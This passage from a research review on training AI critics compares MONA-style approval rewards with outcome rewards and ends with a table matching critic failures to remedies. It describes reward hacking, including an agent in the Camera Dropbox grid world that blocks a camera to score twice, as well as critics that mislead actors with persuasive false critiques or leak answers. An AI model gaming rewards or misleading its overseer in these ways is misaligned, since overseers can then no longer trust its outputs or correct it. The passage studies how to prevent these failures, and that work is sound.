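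To apply MONA to a critic, an overseer would read the question, the first answer and the critique, then rate how useful the critique is likely to be before anyone revises the answer. The overseer could still check the critique's verdict against an answer key, since the critique cannot change whether the first answer was right. So the meta-verifier's ratings and the first stage of Xi and colleagues' method already fit this approach, but the second stage of their method does not. Rating the critique before the revision would also keep the actor's own corrections and mistakes from affecting the critic's reward.

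The approach reduces performance, because a critic won't learn unusual advice that works if the overseer can't see why it should work. The closest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues. Their critic trained on ratings of its critiques alone helped the actor less than their critics trained on outcomes or with TAISCORE. They object that rating a critique alone ignores whether the actor can carry out the advice. An overseer familiar with the actor could take its abilities into account, but would have to predict them.

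Approval also makes the critic's training depend on the overseer's judgment, so a persuasive but false critique can earn a high rating. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA does not prevent reward hacking within a single step. A critic that comments once takes only one step, so MONA's short horizon does little to limit its reward hacking. For such a critic, the useful part of MONA is approval that doesn't depend on outcomes. The horizon matters more when a critic comments over many rounds or can influence an actor that is also in training.

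*RLHS* supports the opposite choice, since waiting for the outcome of a purchase produced more truthful shopping advisers. Farquhar and colleagues accept that hindsight can help with flattery and similar faults in a single reply, but they prefer to address those faults through better oversight, because rewarding outcomes allows strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. For a critic, the choice depends on whether outcomes or the overseer's judgments are harder to game. An answer key is usually more reliable than an overseer for deciding whether a revision is right, but it can't be used to check whether the critique was true.

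Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tested a trained model as the overseer. In Camera Dropbox, a small grid world, an agent should push one box into a hole, but it can block a camera and score twice. In the original results, ordinary reinforcement learning led to this cheating 91.5% of the time. MONA with perfect approval eliminated it, and the agent did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. With the best learned overseer, Heath also saw no cheating, but the agent did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the low figure is probably due more to too little training than to a fault in the overseer.

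Farquhar and colleagues rank several ways of constructing approval by safety. The safest is for overseers to ask whether a step would help them finish the task themselves. A less restrictive option is to predict how useful the step would be to the agent. One of the lowest-ranked options is to let an AI system finish the task in a simulation and reward the result, which is close to rewarding a critic for a frozen actor's revision. In January 2025 they considered MONA probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even rare disguised failures would be unacceptable and the developer doesn't trust the monitor to catch them all.

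### Matching remedies to failures

The table includes the main remedies from earlier sections.

| Failure | Remedy | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Critic approves answers that are probably wrong | Reward correct verdicts first, then verdicts and revisions | Whether the first answer was right |
| Critic pushes needlessly | Reward correct verdicts, and let the actor skip doubtful issues | Whether the first answer was right |
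| Verdict is correct but the fault is invented | Check the critique's claims | Expert ratings of critiques, or marked errors |
| Actor abandons right answers | Train the actor on transitions | Whether each answer was right |
| Critic hands over the answer | Gates that reject such critiques | A judge model's or a person's check for leaks |
| Critic gets credit for the actor's own corrections | Matched runs with and without the critique, or TAISCORE | A score for each revision, or a judge's rating of the whole exchange |
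| Critic misleads the actor | Approve critiques before revision | An overseer's ratings of critiques |
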